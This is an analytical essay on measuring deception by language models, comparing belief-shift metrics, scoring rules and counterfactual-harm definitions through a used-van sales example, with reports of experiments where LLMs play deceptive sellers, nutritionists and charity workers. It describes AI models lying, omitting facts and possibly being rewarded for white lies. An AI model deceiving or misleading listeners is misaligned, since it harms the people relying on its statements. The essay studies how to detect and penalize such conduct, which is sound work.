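Abdulhai and colleagues tested which measure comes closest to what people call deception. They generated conversations between language models in four settings: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two players bargaining over a set of objects. Twenty people rated 60 conversations, 15 from each setting, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). The table gives the correlation between these ratings and each automatic measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

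| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Growth in the listener's distance from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the change in her beliefs, in either direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of the speaker's turns that an LLM judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of turns that the judge says contain false information | 0.609 |
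| Deception rating | The judge's own score from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

The two measures based on the listener's beliefs did best, which suggests that people consider a conversation's effect as well as its wording. The evidence that misalignment is better than regret is weaker. If each conversation counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. A measure that counts honest corrections as deception also came within 0.05 of the top score, so these 60 conversations may not have included many honest corrections.

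The wording of the question matters more for a graded penalty, because the raters judged how deceptive each conversation was rather than how bad the deception was. These can differ, since a seller can completely deceive a buyer about something trivial. The experiment supports using belief shift to measure deceptiveness, but it did not test whether belief shift also measures severity.

How well this measure matches human judgment may also depend on the setting. In a 2024 paper, Abdulhai and colleagues had 50 people rate 1,500 short interactions. The correlation between the ratings and the loss of accuracy in the listener's beliefs was 0.67 for a house sale, 0.37 for small talk between colleagues and 0.25 for nutrition advice. Adding the listener's loss on the task raised the correlations to 0.70, 0.48 and 0.37, so people seem to give some weight to outcomes too.

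More troubling, five of the eight models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested in the housing task scored higher on misalignment when told to be honest with the buyer than when told to lie to her. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which averaged 0.75 under the honest instruction and 0.47 under the deceptive one. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models told to be truthful may overcompensate with caveats, and that safety training may stop others from lying on request. Both explanations are possible, but the measure may also have captured something other than deception.

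Misalignment was also the penalty in the training run described earlier, which cut average task reward by about a quarter. A simpler method, supervised fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations, reduced misalignment to 0.25 and left task reward almost unchanged at 0.52. Abdulhai and colleagues trained and tested with the same measure, so neither result shows that people would find the trained models less deceptive.

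Abdulhai and colleagues describe the first run's fall in misalignment, from 0.49 to 0.11, as a 77.6% reduction in deception, but that percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set. The raw housing scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a seller who left the buyer exactly as wrong as before would score 0.67. The score of 0.49 before training would then mean that the average buyer already finished the conversation closer to the truth, and that training made the seller more informative. A developer who penalized every rescaled score above zero would penalize even sellers who had improved the buyer's beliefs.

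### Scoring rules as distances

Belief misalignment measures distance by subtraction, so a move from 0.6 to 0.9 counts the same as a move from 0.1 to 0.4. Some scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a probability against the truth, treat these moves very differently. The Brier score, used earlier to grade a speaker's stated probability, works equally well for a listener's belief. When the engine is faulty, her Brier score is the square of the probability she gives to the engine being sound. Her log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gives to the truth.

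For statement 1, the Brier penalty rises from 0.6² = 0.36 to 0.9² = 0.81, and the log penalty from −ln 0.4 = 0.92 to −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Some writers also count the squared error on "the engine is faulty", which would double the Brier figures. McCutcheon explains in a paper on scoring rules that the single square, or "half Brier" score, is more common for questions with two possible answers.

Which lie is largest can depend on the choice of rule. Statement 1 can be compared with lies the seller tells two other buyers about the same faulty engine. One buyer is already 90% sure that the engine is sound, and the seller raises this to 99% by claiming that his mechanic checked it last week. The other has seen oil under the van and thinks there is only a 5% chance that the engine is sound, which the seller raises to 40%.

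| Buyer | Probability that the engine is sound | Rise in simple distance | Rise in Brier penalty | Rise in log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original buyer | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.45** | 1.39 |
| Confident buyer | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.17 | **2.30** |
| Suspicious buyer | 0.05 to 0.40 | **0.35** | 0.16 | 0.46 |

A different lie ranks as the worst under each rule. The log score is the most sensitive to beliefs near certainty and has no upper limit. Taking the confident buyer from 99% to 99.9% would add another 2.30, and making her completely certain would add an infinite penalty, so a developer who used the log score in training would have to cap it. At a price of $9,000, only the lie to the original buyer changes what a buyer does. The confident buyer would have bought the van anyway, and the suspicious one still declines. The Brier score also ranks the lie to the original buyer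 as the worst, but this is a coincidence, since its formula doesn't include the price.

A strong argument against simple distance is that, unlike the Brier and log scores, it is not "strictly proper". Under a strictly proper score, a person who holds a probability expects it to score better than any other. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) shows how simple distance fails this test with the example of an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball, from which someone draws one at random. A person who gives each color a probability of 1/3 has a total error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person who absurdly gives every color a probability of zero has a total error of only 1.

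The same defect can make an honest warning look like deception. Suppose ten buyers are each certain that their van has a sound engine, but four of the vans are faulty. The seller does not know which four, so he truthfully tells every buyer that there is a 40% chance of a fault. Each buyer's probability of a sound engine falls from 1 to 0.6. By simple distance, their total error rises from 4 to 6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8, so the warning counts as a small deception. The total Brier penalty, however, falls from 4 to 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.4. A developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty should not use simple distance on probabilities.

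Abdulhai and colleagues avoid this problem because their judge records only yes or no for each fact, which makes simple distance and squared distance equal. But yes-or-no records can miss changes in confidence. If a lie raised the van buyer's belief that the engine is sound from 0.6 to 0.9, a judge who rounds to the likelier answer would write "believes the engine is sound" both times, and the lie would score zero even though it sold the van.

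There is less agreement on which proper rule to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions on a good measure of accuracy that single out the Brier score. Levinstein argues instead that the right rule depends on the decisions a person expects to face. Suppose the buyer will be offered bets that pay $1 if the engine is sound, at prices spread evenly between $0 and $1. If her probability is x, she accepts every bet that costs less than $x. The engine is faulty, so she loses the price of each bet she accepts, and her average loss over all the prices offered is x²/2 dollars. That is 18 cents when x is 0.6 and 40.5 cents when x is 0.9, half the Brier penalties. The log score suits someone who expects far more bets at prices close to $0 or $1, where a small mistake about a near-certainty is expensive.

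Unlike the purely mathematical arguments, Levinstein's approach gives a developer a reason to prefer one rule over others. But the developer must know what listeners will use their beliefs for, and the developer of a model that answers questions from the public knows little about this.

### Which signals mislead

Philosophers have argued about a similar question in signaling games, where a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. The signals need no agreed meaning, so the games can describe animals as well as people. Brian Skyrms proposed that a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. He called such a signal deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

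Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that Skyrms's definition of misinformation covers too much. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities move from 1/3 for each cup to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. One of the two remaining cups is empty, but you now assign a higher probability to the ball being under it. By Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, although all you did was rule out a false possibility. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that the account also labels some perfectly cooperative signaling as deceptive.

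Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They leave open which scoring rule should measure accuracy, because the proposed rules usually agree on whether a signal moved the receiver toward the truth or away from it. That is enough to sort signals into misleading and not misleading. Setting a graded penalty also requires measuring how far the signal moved the receiver, and the example of the three van buyers shows how much the rules differ on this distance.

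The rules can even disagree about whether a statement helped or misled the listener. Suppose a buyer assigns a probability of 0.1 to an engine fault, 0.8 to a gearbox fault and 0.1 to no fault. The engine is faulty, and the seller says truthfully, "There is a fault." Her probabilities become 1/9, 8/9 and 0. The statement helped her according to the log penalty, which falls from 2.30 to 2.20, but misled her according to the Brier penalty, which is summed over all three possibilities and rises from 1.46 to 1.58. The Brier penalty rises because it penalizes concentrating belief on one wrong answer.

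In other work, Fallis and Lewis conclude from cases of this kind that the Brier score is not a good measure of accuracy. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls that conclusion hasty. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* replies that the argument ignores that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. A gearbox fault is arguably closer to an engine fault than no fault is, so the buyer may have made progress after all. The paper recommends weighted scoring rules that account for this closeness. A judge who used them would have to decide which falsehoods are close to the truth, which again raises Miller's problem of choosing a vocabulary.

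The verdict can also depend on how the judge divides up the possibilities. Suppose the buyer thinks an engine fault, a gearbox fault and no fault are equally likely. The seller knows that the engine is faulty and says, truthfully, "The gearbox is fine." As in the cup game, the buyer's probability for the truth, an engine fault, rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the Brier and log scores both improve. But if the judge scores only the claim "the van has no fault", both scores get worse, because her probability for that false claim has also risen from 1/3 to 1/2. For someone deciding whether to buy a van, it is better to score that single claim, and Skyrms's verdict is then correct. Fallis and Lewis are right about the ball because the player wants to know which cup it is under.

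### Listeners who trust and listeners who don't

Animal mimicry is a harder case for any measure based on belief. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When the trick was new, a male who saw the flash became too confident that he had found a mate. Once the males' responses have adapted, a male can conclude from the flash only that he has found either a mate or a predator, and the flash does not change the relative odds of the two. Fallis and Lewis accept that the predator's flash is then no longer misleading or deceptive, even though the male still gets eaten. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares this with an executive's question about whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows people are lying.

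Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds. *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what a signal means, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver. On this approach, we need an account of the signal's content, as well as the receiver's probabilities before and after it, to decide whether she was misled.

The van seller's claim about the owners raises the same difficulty. He lied, but the buyer did not believe him, so the belief shift is zero. The same happens when a listener expects exaggeration and discounts it. The best reply is that belief shift measures deception, and nobody was deceived. Abdulhai and colleagues say that counts or ratings of the speaker's statements may be more appropriate for judging intent. A developer who wants to discourage failed lies would therefore need a separate penalty for the attempt, with its own measure of size.

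At the other extreme is a trusting listener, and the more she trusts the speaker, the higher the same lie scores. Abdulhai and colleagues model a naive listener as one who assumes that whatever the speaker tells her about a fact is true with some fixed probability. The van buyer starts with odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, that the engine is sound. If she thinks the seller tells the truth six times out of seven, his statement multiplies those odds by six, to 9 to 1, which gives the probability of 0.9 used in the example.

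| How often she thinks he tells the truth | Her probability after "The engine is sound" | Rise in simple distance | Rise in Brier penalty | Rise in log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 times in 5 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 6 times in 7 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.39 |
| 99 times in 100 | 0.993 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 4.09 |

One argument for accepting these differences is that a seller who lies to someone who trusts him completely misleads her more than he would mislead a skeptic, and many people would think that worse. But a speaker often cannot tell how trusting the listener is, so his penalty depends partly on luck. A developer can remove the luck by scoring every statement against the same standard listener, but the scores then ignore the difference between fooling a skeptic and exploiting someone gullible.

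### Simulated listeners

In training, the listener is usually a language model, and the judge's guesses about the listener's beliefs can be poor. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment would overstate deception if the listener read too much into minor cues, and understate it if the listener resisted changing beliefs. They say their own results avoid this problem because their listener is rational, but their sample conversations give reason to doubt this.

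In one of them, a charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya but never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and has no full-time team. The LLM judge finds no deceptive statement, but misalignment is 0.25, and Abdulhai and colleagues credit the measure with catching the omission. The donor's recorded beliefs do not support this. Before the conversation, she already believed that the charity had helped 100 children and had a full-time team, so neither belief added to the score. The whole 0.25 came from other changes in her beliefs. She stopped believing in the Kenyan kitchen, which the worker had described throughout, and started to believe that the charity had high costs.

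This example also shows a limitation of the measure. The baseline is what the listener believed beforehand, so a speaker who leaves the listener's false beliefs alone scores zero. Sobel's definition, which compares a message with the other messages the speaker could have sent, would count the charity worker's silence as deception. A judge could apply this definition by asking what the donor would have believed if the worker had told her everything, but that requires simulating a second conversation.

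In the nutrition example, the patient ends with two false beliefs and a misalignment of 0.33. One false belief is that exercise does not boost energy, although the nutritionist had truthfully recommended it as one of the best ways to do so. The patient had said at the start that she did not want to exercise, and the judge may have mistaken this preference for a belief.

The measured size of every lie could also depend on which model plays the listener. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and questions about safety, and measured how often each model changed its stated position. The rate was 54.7% for GPT-5 and 24.9% for Claude-4-Sonnet. When one model tried to persuade the other by giving it information, the rates were 72.7% and 27.2%. Moral positions may not change in the same way as beliefs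 about an engine, but the gap suggests that the same sales talk could score two or three times higher with one simulated buyer than with another.

Changes in a listener's stated beliefs may not match changes in its behavior. In the same experiment, Geng and colleagues also tracked what the models did when a task required them to act on a position. After the debates, GPT-5 had changed its behavior in 40.6% of cases and Claude-4-Sonnet in 40.0%, although GPT-5 had changed its stated position more than twice as often. Listeners can also stop acting on their beliefs. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that detect when a partner behaves unexpectedly. Such an agent cannot work out how its partner is deceiving it, but it switches to a defensive strategy that does not depend on its beliefs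 about the partner. A measure based on belief alone would not capture that protection.

Another option is to measure the beliefs of real people. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), 240 people watched part of an agent's path, guessed where it was heading, rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and named the second most likely destination. Their answers were enough to show that one algorithm for planning deceptive paths misled people more than another. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) describes a way to track belief without asking questions. A person watching a robot keeps a pad on the screen near the target she thinks the robot is heading for. The distance between the pad and the true target measures her error, and the pad's movements measure her uncertainty, with later movements counting for more.

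Both experiments had a single hidden fact and a short list of possible answers. A listener's beliefs are harder to track in conversations, and training needs many conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues used about 9,700 pairs of dialogues to train one model to sell one kind of thing. People could not report their beliefs on that scale, but they could do so often enough to check whether a simulated listener's beliefs change about as much as a real listener's.

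### Which facts count

The list of facts determines what the measure can detect. If the only entry for the van were "it passed its inspection", the seller's misleading remark would score as an improvement, because the buyer became more certain of something true. The remark counts as deceptive only if the engine is also on the list. Abdulhai and colleagues give a similar example, in which a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms and the buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. They left such connections between facts out of their experiments because human raters would have struggled to judge the conversations reliably.

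Another problem with adding up the facts is that corrections cancel out lies. A buyer might wrongly believe that a van has a radio, a spare wheel and a tow bar, and correctly suspect that its engine is faulty. The seller corrects the first three beliefs but persuades her that the engine is sound. If each belief counts only as right or wrong, she now has two fewer errors, so the seller gets the same score as if he had corrected two mistakes and told no lie. A judge could prevent this by adding up only the facts on which she is now further from the truth.

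Using a standard listener still gives every fact the same weight. Suppose a standard buyer believes sellers six times out of seven, has not seen the registration papers and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the van has had one owner. The lie about the owners raises that probability to 0.86, a shift of 0.36. The lie about the engine shifts her belief by only 0.30. So although using a standard listener solved the problem of the disbelieved lie, it makes a lie about a $100 matter count as worse than a lie about the engine.

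It is natural to weight each fact by how much the listener cares about it. In their 2024 paper, Abdulhai and colleagues gave every simulated buyer a set of preferences, but their formula does not use them. They leave open whether a speaker has deceived someone whose beliefs become slightly less accurate overall but more accurate on the points that matter for her decision. With weights, the answer depends on the size of each change.

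For the van, the weights could be in dollars. A sound engine adds $8,000 to the van's value for the buyer, and having had a single owner adds $100. The engine lie then scores 0.30 × $8,000 = $2,400 and the ownership lie about 0.36 × $100 = $36, a far more sensible ranking. The $2,400 is the amount by which the engine lie inflated her estimate of the van's value, from $8,800 to $11,200. It doesn't measure her loss from paying $9,000 for a van worth $4,000 to her, and it is the same whether she buys the van or the bank's inspector stops her.

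## Harm that follows from the deception

The engine lie raised the buyer's estimate of the van's value by $2,400, but she lost $5,000 by buying it. Harm is this loss, compared with what would have happened otherwise. If the seller had said nothing, she would not have bought the van, so his four statements score as follows.

| Statement | What happened | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "The engine is sound" | She bought the faulty van | $5,000 |
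| 2. "It has had one owner" | She declined | $0 |
| 3. "It passed its inspection" | She bought the faulty van | $5,000 |
| 4. "The engine is sound" | The bank's inspection stopped the sale | $0 |

The misleading truth scores as high as the engine lie, and the lie she didn't believe scores zero. Statements 1 and 4 are a bigger problem, because they are the same lie, but one costs the buyer $5,000 and the other costs at most an inspection fee.

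### Compared with what?

A judge also has to decide whether "otherwise" means that the seller says nothing or that he tells the truth. Suppose the price is $8,500 instead of $9,000. Before the seller speaks, the buyer values the van at $8,800 on average, so she would buy it even if he said nothing. He falsely tells her the engine is sound, she buys, and she is $4,500 worse off than if she had kept her money. The lie cost her nothing compared with silence, but $4,500 compared with the truth, which would have stopped her from buying.

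*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a formal definition of harm that makes this choice explicit. The definition builds on the most widely accepted philosophical account, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. That account leaves open what the agent would have done instead, so the definition compares the action with a chosen default action. The calculation has four steps.

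1. Record how well off the person is after the action.
2. Work out how well off she would have been, in the same circumstances, if the agent had taken the default action.
3. Subtract the first amount from the second, and replace a negative result with zero.
4. If the default action could have led to several outcomes, average the results, weighting each by its probability given what actually happened.

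Harm is the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)), where U is the person's utility. The right default depends on the question. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when measuring the harm a medicine does, and standard clinical practice when measuring the harm of a negligent medical decision.

A seller's default could be to stay silent, to tell the truth about the point he raised, or to disclose the fault. The table shows the harm to a buyer who needs no bank inspection, at a price of $8,500.

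| What the seller says | Compared with silence | Compared with the truth on the same point | Compared with disclosing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The engine is sound" | $0 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| "It has had one owner" | $0 | $0 | $4,500 |
| "It passed its inspection" | $0 | $0 | $4,500 |
| Nothing | $0 | – | $4,500 |

With silence as the default, the seller pays nothing for lying to someone who was about to make the mistake anyway. With disclosure as the default, he pays $4,500 for a lie about the owners that had no effect on the buyer, and the same amount for keeping quiet. The penalties in the middle column are sensible for both lies but don't account for the misleading truth.

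A developer could combine harm with belief shift. The judge would first check whether the statement moved the buyer further from the truth about the engine. If it did, the judge would charge the seller for how much worse off she was than if the seller had disclosed the truth. The engine lie and the inspection remark would each score $4,500, and the ownership lie would score zero. Silence would also score zero, so the developer would need another way to penalize omissions.

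Measured harm can also disappear when two deceptions have the same effect. Suppose the price is $9,000 again, and the seller claims that the engine is sound and that the van passed its inspection. Either claim alone would have sold the van. If the judge removes one and keeps the other, the buyer still buys, so neither claim is counted as harmful by itself, although together they cost her $5,000. The judge can avoid this by replacing everything the seller said with the default and scoring the conversation as a whole. Richens and colleagues argue that the cases where this kind of comparison seems to fail are the same ones that cause problems for theories of causation, and that a formal causal analysis can resolve them.

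### Whether people avoid harmful lies

In *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), the economist Uri Gneezy tested how the size of the harm affects lying. A sender knew how much two options would pay each player, but the receiver did not. The sender told the receiver which option would pay the receiver more, and the receiver then chose one. Gneezy varied the sender's gain from a successful lie and the receiver's loss separately. He also had other participants choose between the same pairs of payments without having to lie.

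| Gain to the liar | Loss to the receiver | Share of senders who lied | Share who took the money when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

When the receiver's loss rose from $1 to $10 and the liar's gain stayed at $1, the share of people who lied fell by about half. People were also less willing to take $1 at a cost of $10 to someone else when no lie was involved, so the drop may not show that people consider a lie worse when it does more harm.

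Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, argue that this second effect could explain the first. They hypothesize that some people never lie, and that everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. Dividing the share who lied by the share who took the money gives 55%, 40% and 58%, which vary much less than the raw figures. Hurkens and Kartik could not reject their hypothesis using either Gneezy's data or their own new experiments. If they are right, Gneezy's results show that people care about other people's losses, but not that a larger loss makes the lying itself worse.

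Some of the senders who told the truth may also have been trying to deceive. Vanberg's *Who never tells a lie?* describes a replication in which Matthias Sutter asked senders what they expected the receiver to do. Sutter concluded that a significant fraction told the truth because they expected the receiver to do the opposite of what they recommended.

### Lies that help the listener

A lie can leave the listener better off. Erat and Gneezy (2012), in *White Lies*, told senders that a die had landed on 2 and asked them to report the number to a receiver, who then chose a number. If the receiver chose 2, both players got $20, and otherwise both got $30. A lie that the receiver believed earned each player an extra $10. Even so, 35% of senders told the truth, which Erat and Gneezy took as evidence that many people consider lying wrong whatever its consequences.

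Vanberg repeated the experiment and found a similar share of truth-tellers, 32 of 106 senders (30%). But 24 of those 32 said in a questionnaire that they expected the receiver to choose a different number, so most of them were not giving up money to be honest. Depending on how he treated the unclear cases, between 6% and 16% of the senders acted as though they objected to lying itself. These percentages are rough because senders were not paid for their questionnaire answers. He then ran two new experiments designed to make senders confident that the receiver would believe them. He found no evidence of an objection to lying itself, and in one of the two, no sender told the truth. These results make the original interpretation hard to defend.

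If harm is the receiver's payment after the truth minus her payment after the lie, a helpful lie gets a negative score. In this game, a successful lie scores $20 − $30 = −$10. Subtracting a negative penalty raises the reward, so a developer who used this score as the penalty would reward a model for telling white lies. The formula from Richens and colleagues avoids this by counting negative harm as zero and recording the $10 separately as a benefit.

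They keep the two separate because options with the same net result can do very different amounts of harm. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived. Half of those killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 deaths per patient.

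A lie can cause no net loss and still leave some of the people deceived badly out of pocket. Suppose a mechanic misreads the tests on eight vans, and the seller therefore believes that all eight engines are faulty. He tells eight buyers that their engines are sound, and each pays $9,000. In fact only three engines are faulty. Five buyers gain $3,000 each and three lose $5,000 each. The net loss is zero, although the seller lied to all eight buyers. Counting benefit and harm separately gives $15,000 of each.

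To account for harm in decisions, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the person's utility, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. When λ is 0, the agent is indifferent between making the eight sales and making none. When λ is 1, it needs $2 of benefit to justify each dollar of harm, so it would rather not make the sales.

### How courts grade fraud by loss

Federal courts in the United States already grade deception by harm. A judge sentencing someone for fraud calculates an offense level, and a higher level means a longer recommended sentence. Section 2B1.1 of the sentencing guidelines raises the level according to the amount of money lost. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) set out a new loss table with an effective date of November 1, 2026.

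| Loss | Levels added | Previous threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 or less | 0 | $6,500 |
| More than $9,000 | 2 | $6,500 |
| More than $20,000 | 4 | $15,000 |
| More than $55,000 | 6 | $40,000 |
| More than $150,000 | 8 | $95,000 |
| More than $200,000 | 10 | $150,000 |
| More than $350,000 | 12 | $250,000 |
| More than $750,000 | 14 | $550,000 |
| More than $2 million | 16 | $1.5 million |
| More than $5 million | 18 | $3.5 million |
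| More than $15 million | 20 | $9.5 million |
| More than $35 million | 22 | $25 million |
| More than $90 million | 24 | $65 million |
| More than $200 million | 26 | $150 million |
| More than $350 million | 28 | $250 million |
| More than $750 million | 30 | $550 million |

The levels rise much more slowly than the loss. On average, each further increase of two levels requires a loss about 2.2 times as large as the previous one did. The van buyer's $5,000 would add no levels.

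The new thresholds account for inflation since 2014. The Commission reasoned that a given sum now reflects somewhat less harm and culpability than it did then. It multiplied the old figures by about 1.36 and rounded them, which moved some thresholds much more than others. A fraud of $140,000, for example, now adds six levels instead of eight. The Commission estimates in its *2025 2026 Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment* that 1,680 people would have received lower sentences if the changes to all the affected guidelines had applied in fiscal year 2024.

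Courts have disagreed about how to punish a fraud that fails. In *United States v. Banks*, the defendant ran a scheme involving phony currency trades. He tried to withdraw $264,000 and got nothing, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Third Circuit Rejects “Intended Loss” as Basis to Sentence Economic Crimes*. The trial court sentenced him on the loss he had intended, which raised his offense level from 7 to 19, according to Paul Hastings' *The Impact of United States v. Banks on Securities and Commodities Fraud*. In 2022 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that approach because the guideline itself said only "loss", which the court read as actual loss. The rule about intended loss appeared only in the commentary.

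The U.S. Sentencing Commission responded with *Amendment 827*, in effect since November 2024, which moved into the guideline the rule that loss is the greater of actual and intended loss. Actual loss is the resulting financial harm that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, was possible. Intended loss is the financial harm the defendant purposely tried to inflict, even if it could never have happened, as in a police sting. The court can use the offender's gain instead only if there was a loss that it cannot reasonably determine.

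If the seller meant the buyer to pay $9,000 for a van worth $4,000 to her, statements 1 and 4 both have an intended loss of $5,000, and the inspector's intervention no longer affects the score. But the lie about the owners is hard to score. The intended loss is $100 if the seller lied to make the van's history look $100 better, and $5,000 if he lied to get rid of a van with a faulty engine. A judge would have to establish his purpose, and a language model's purposes are at least as hard to establish as its beliefs.

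Intended loss can also produce very high scores for schemes that hurt nobody. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Albert Upshur*, a tax case under a related guideline, the actual loss was zero and the intended loss was $325 million. The recommended range was 324 to 348 months in prison. The trial judge imposed 84 months, about a quarter of the recommended minimum, evidently because he or she thought the loss figure, or something else in the calculation, overstated the offense.

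Ifrah Law's *White-Collar Sentencing Under the Amended Guidelines* reports that judges, lawyers and commentators have long thought the guideline puts too much weight on loss and too little on culpability. The commentary used to allow a lower sentence when the offense level would "substantially overstate" how serious an offense was. The U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted that passage in November 2025, when it removed such departures throughout the guidelines. According to the Commission's *Appendix B Part III*, this did not mean that it had rejected the reasons behind them.

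Loss can understate an offense too. The definition covers only harm that is readily measurable in money, so it leaves out emotional distress and damage to reputation. It also treats $5,000 as the same loss to a rich buyer and a poor one, which a measure based on the victim's utility would not. The U.S. Sentencing Commission had proposed restructuring the loss table and revising the other factors that adjust a fraud sentence. *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in April the Commission adopted the inflation adjustment and took no action on several more far-reaching changes. The new table keeps all 16 rows.

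Investors' civil claims depend more on what the deception caused than regulators' penalties do. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) note in *Truth and Deception* that the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission can penalize a company for a material misstatement without evidence that any investor relied on it. Damages at trial, however, typically depend on loss causation, meaning that the misstatement must have caused the investor's loss.

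A similar test would be useful for the van. Suppose a tree falls on it and destroys it the day after the sale. The buyer would have kept her $9,000 without the lie, so a judge who only compares the two outcomes would put the harm at $9,000. But the lie concealed a faulty engine and had nothing to do with the tree. A judge who counts only the loss from the concealed fault would still put the harm at $5,000.

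### Luck, delay and many listeners

Whether the seller's lie scores $5,000 or nothing depends on whether the buyer's bank requires an inspection, which the seller does not control. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. One defense of counting outcomes is that a buyer who lost $5,000 has a complaint that a buyer who lost nothing does not. The human ratings that Abdulhai and colleagues collected in 2024 also seem to reflect outcomes.

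Luck matters less in training than in a courtroom, because a model tells many lies and training responds mainly to average rewards. Suppose banks require inspections for seven buyers in ten, and the engine lie costs the other three $5,000 each. The average loss is then 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,500, and a penalty proportional to harm discourages the lie about as much as a fixed penalty of $1,500 would. Individual scores are noisy, with a standard deviation of about $2,300, so estimating the average with a standard error of 10% would take about 230 conversations. The two penalties are also no longer equivalent if the first isn't proportional to the loss. If the first $9,000 of loss carried no penalty, as in the sentencing table, the seller would never be penalized for this lie, however often it succeeded.

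Real harm may also come too late to use in training. A buyer might discover a faulty engine months after the sale, but a training algorithm needs a reward soon after the conversation. The platform in Yang and colleagues' marketplace simulation waits for complaints, which would miss every fault that the buyer never notices or never traces to the seller.

Simulated buyers make this harm easier to measure. The developer specifies what a faulty van is worth, so the judge can compute the loss as soon as the buyer decides. The judge can also return the same buyer to the start of the conversation, replace the seller's statements with the default, and see what she does. A language model playing the buyer may answer differently each time, so the judge would need several runs of each version. The result is only as realistic as the simulated buyer and the dollar values in the scenario. In a real conversation,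 the developer would have to predict the loss and score the expected harm instead.

Tracing harm is harder when one statement reaches many people. Suppose a dealer's website falsely describes faulty vans as sound. Of every 100 visitors who see the claim, 60 buy a van for $9,000, compared with 40 of every 100 who see the same page without the claim. If the lie put off no one who would otherwise have bought, it caused 20 purchases and, at a loss of $5,000 each, $100,000 of harm. But it may have put off some of those buyers, perhaps because it sounded too good to be true. If it put off all 40 of them and persuaded the other 60 visitors, it caused 60 purchases and $300,000 of harm. The sales figures alone are not enough to determine where in this range the harm falls.

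If the developer can assume that the claim deterred nobody, the figure is exactly $100,000. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies similar reasoning to software that helps experts make predictions. The software harms an expert only if she would have been right without it, which nobody can observe once she has used it. Under certain assumptions, though, ordinary data are enough to estimate or bound the average harm. Such an average could help set the penalty for a type of lie, but it would not identify which listeners the lie had hurt.

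Measuring a lie by its harm also leaves out whatever is wrong with a harmless lie. Vanberg's results suggest that few people will give up money to avoid telling one, but that is weak evidence about whether it is wrong. Followers of Kant hold that lying is wrong even when its consequences are good. A developer may also want a model that doesn't lie at all, because users who catch it in a harmless lie have less reason to trust it on important matters.

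The sentencing guidelines offer a partial solution. Banks's offense level would still have been 7 without any loss, because the loss table only adds to a starting level. A developer could likewise set a fixed penalty for every lie and increase it for harm. Statements 2 and 4 would then both be penalized, but by the same amount, even though one was a disbelieved claim about a $100 matter and the other would have cost the buyer $5,000 if the bank had not sent an inspector.

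## Stakes of the decision the listener faces

The disbelieved claim about the owners and the engine lie that the bank's inspector caught differ in stakes but not in harm. Stakes depend on what the buyer would lose by acting on the statement, so the inspector's visit doesn't change them.

The calculation needs a model of the listener, and Abdulhai and colleagues describe a suitable one. Their listener has a list of possible actions and a reward function, which gives the value to her of each action in each state of the world. She picks the action with the highest expected reward given her beliefs. If s is the true state and r(s, a) is her reward for taking action a in that state, then:

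stakes = r(s, her best action given the truth) − r(s, the action she would take if she believed the statement)

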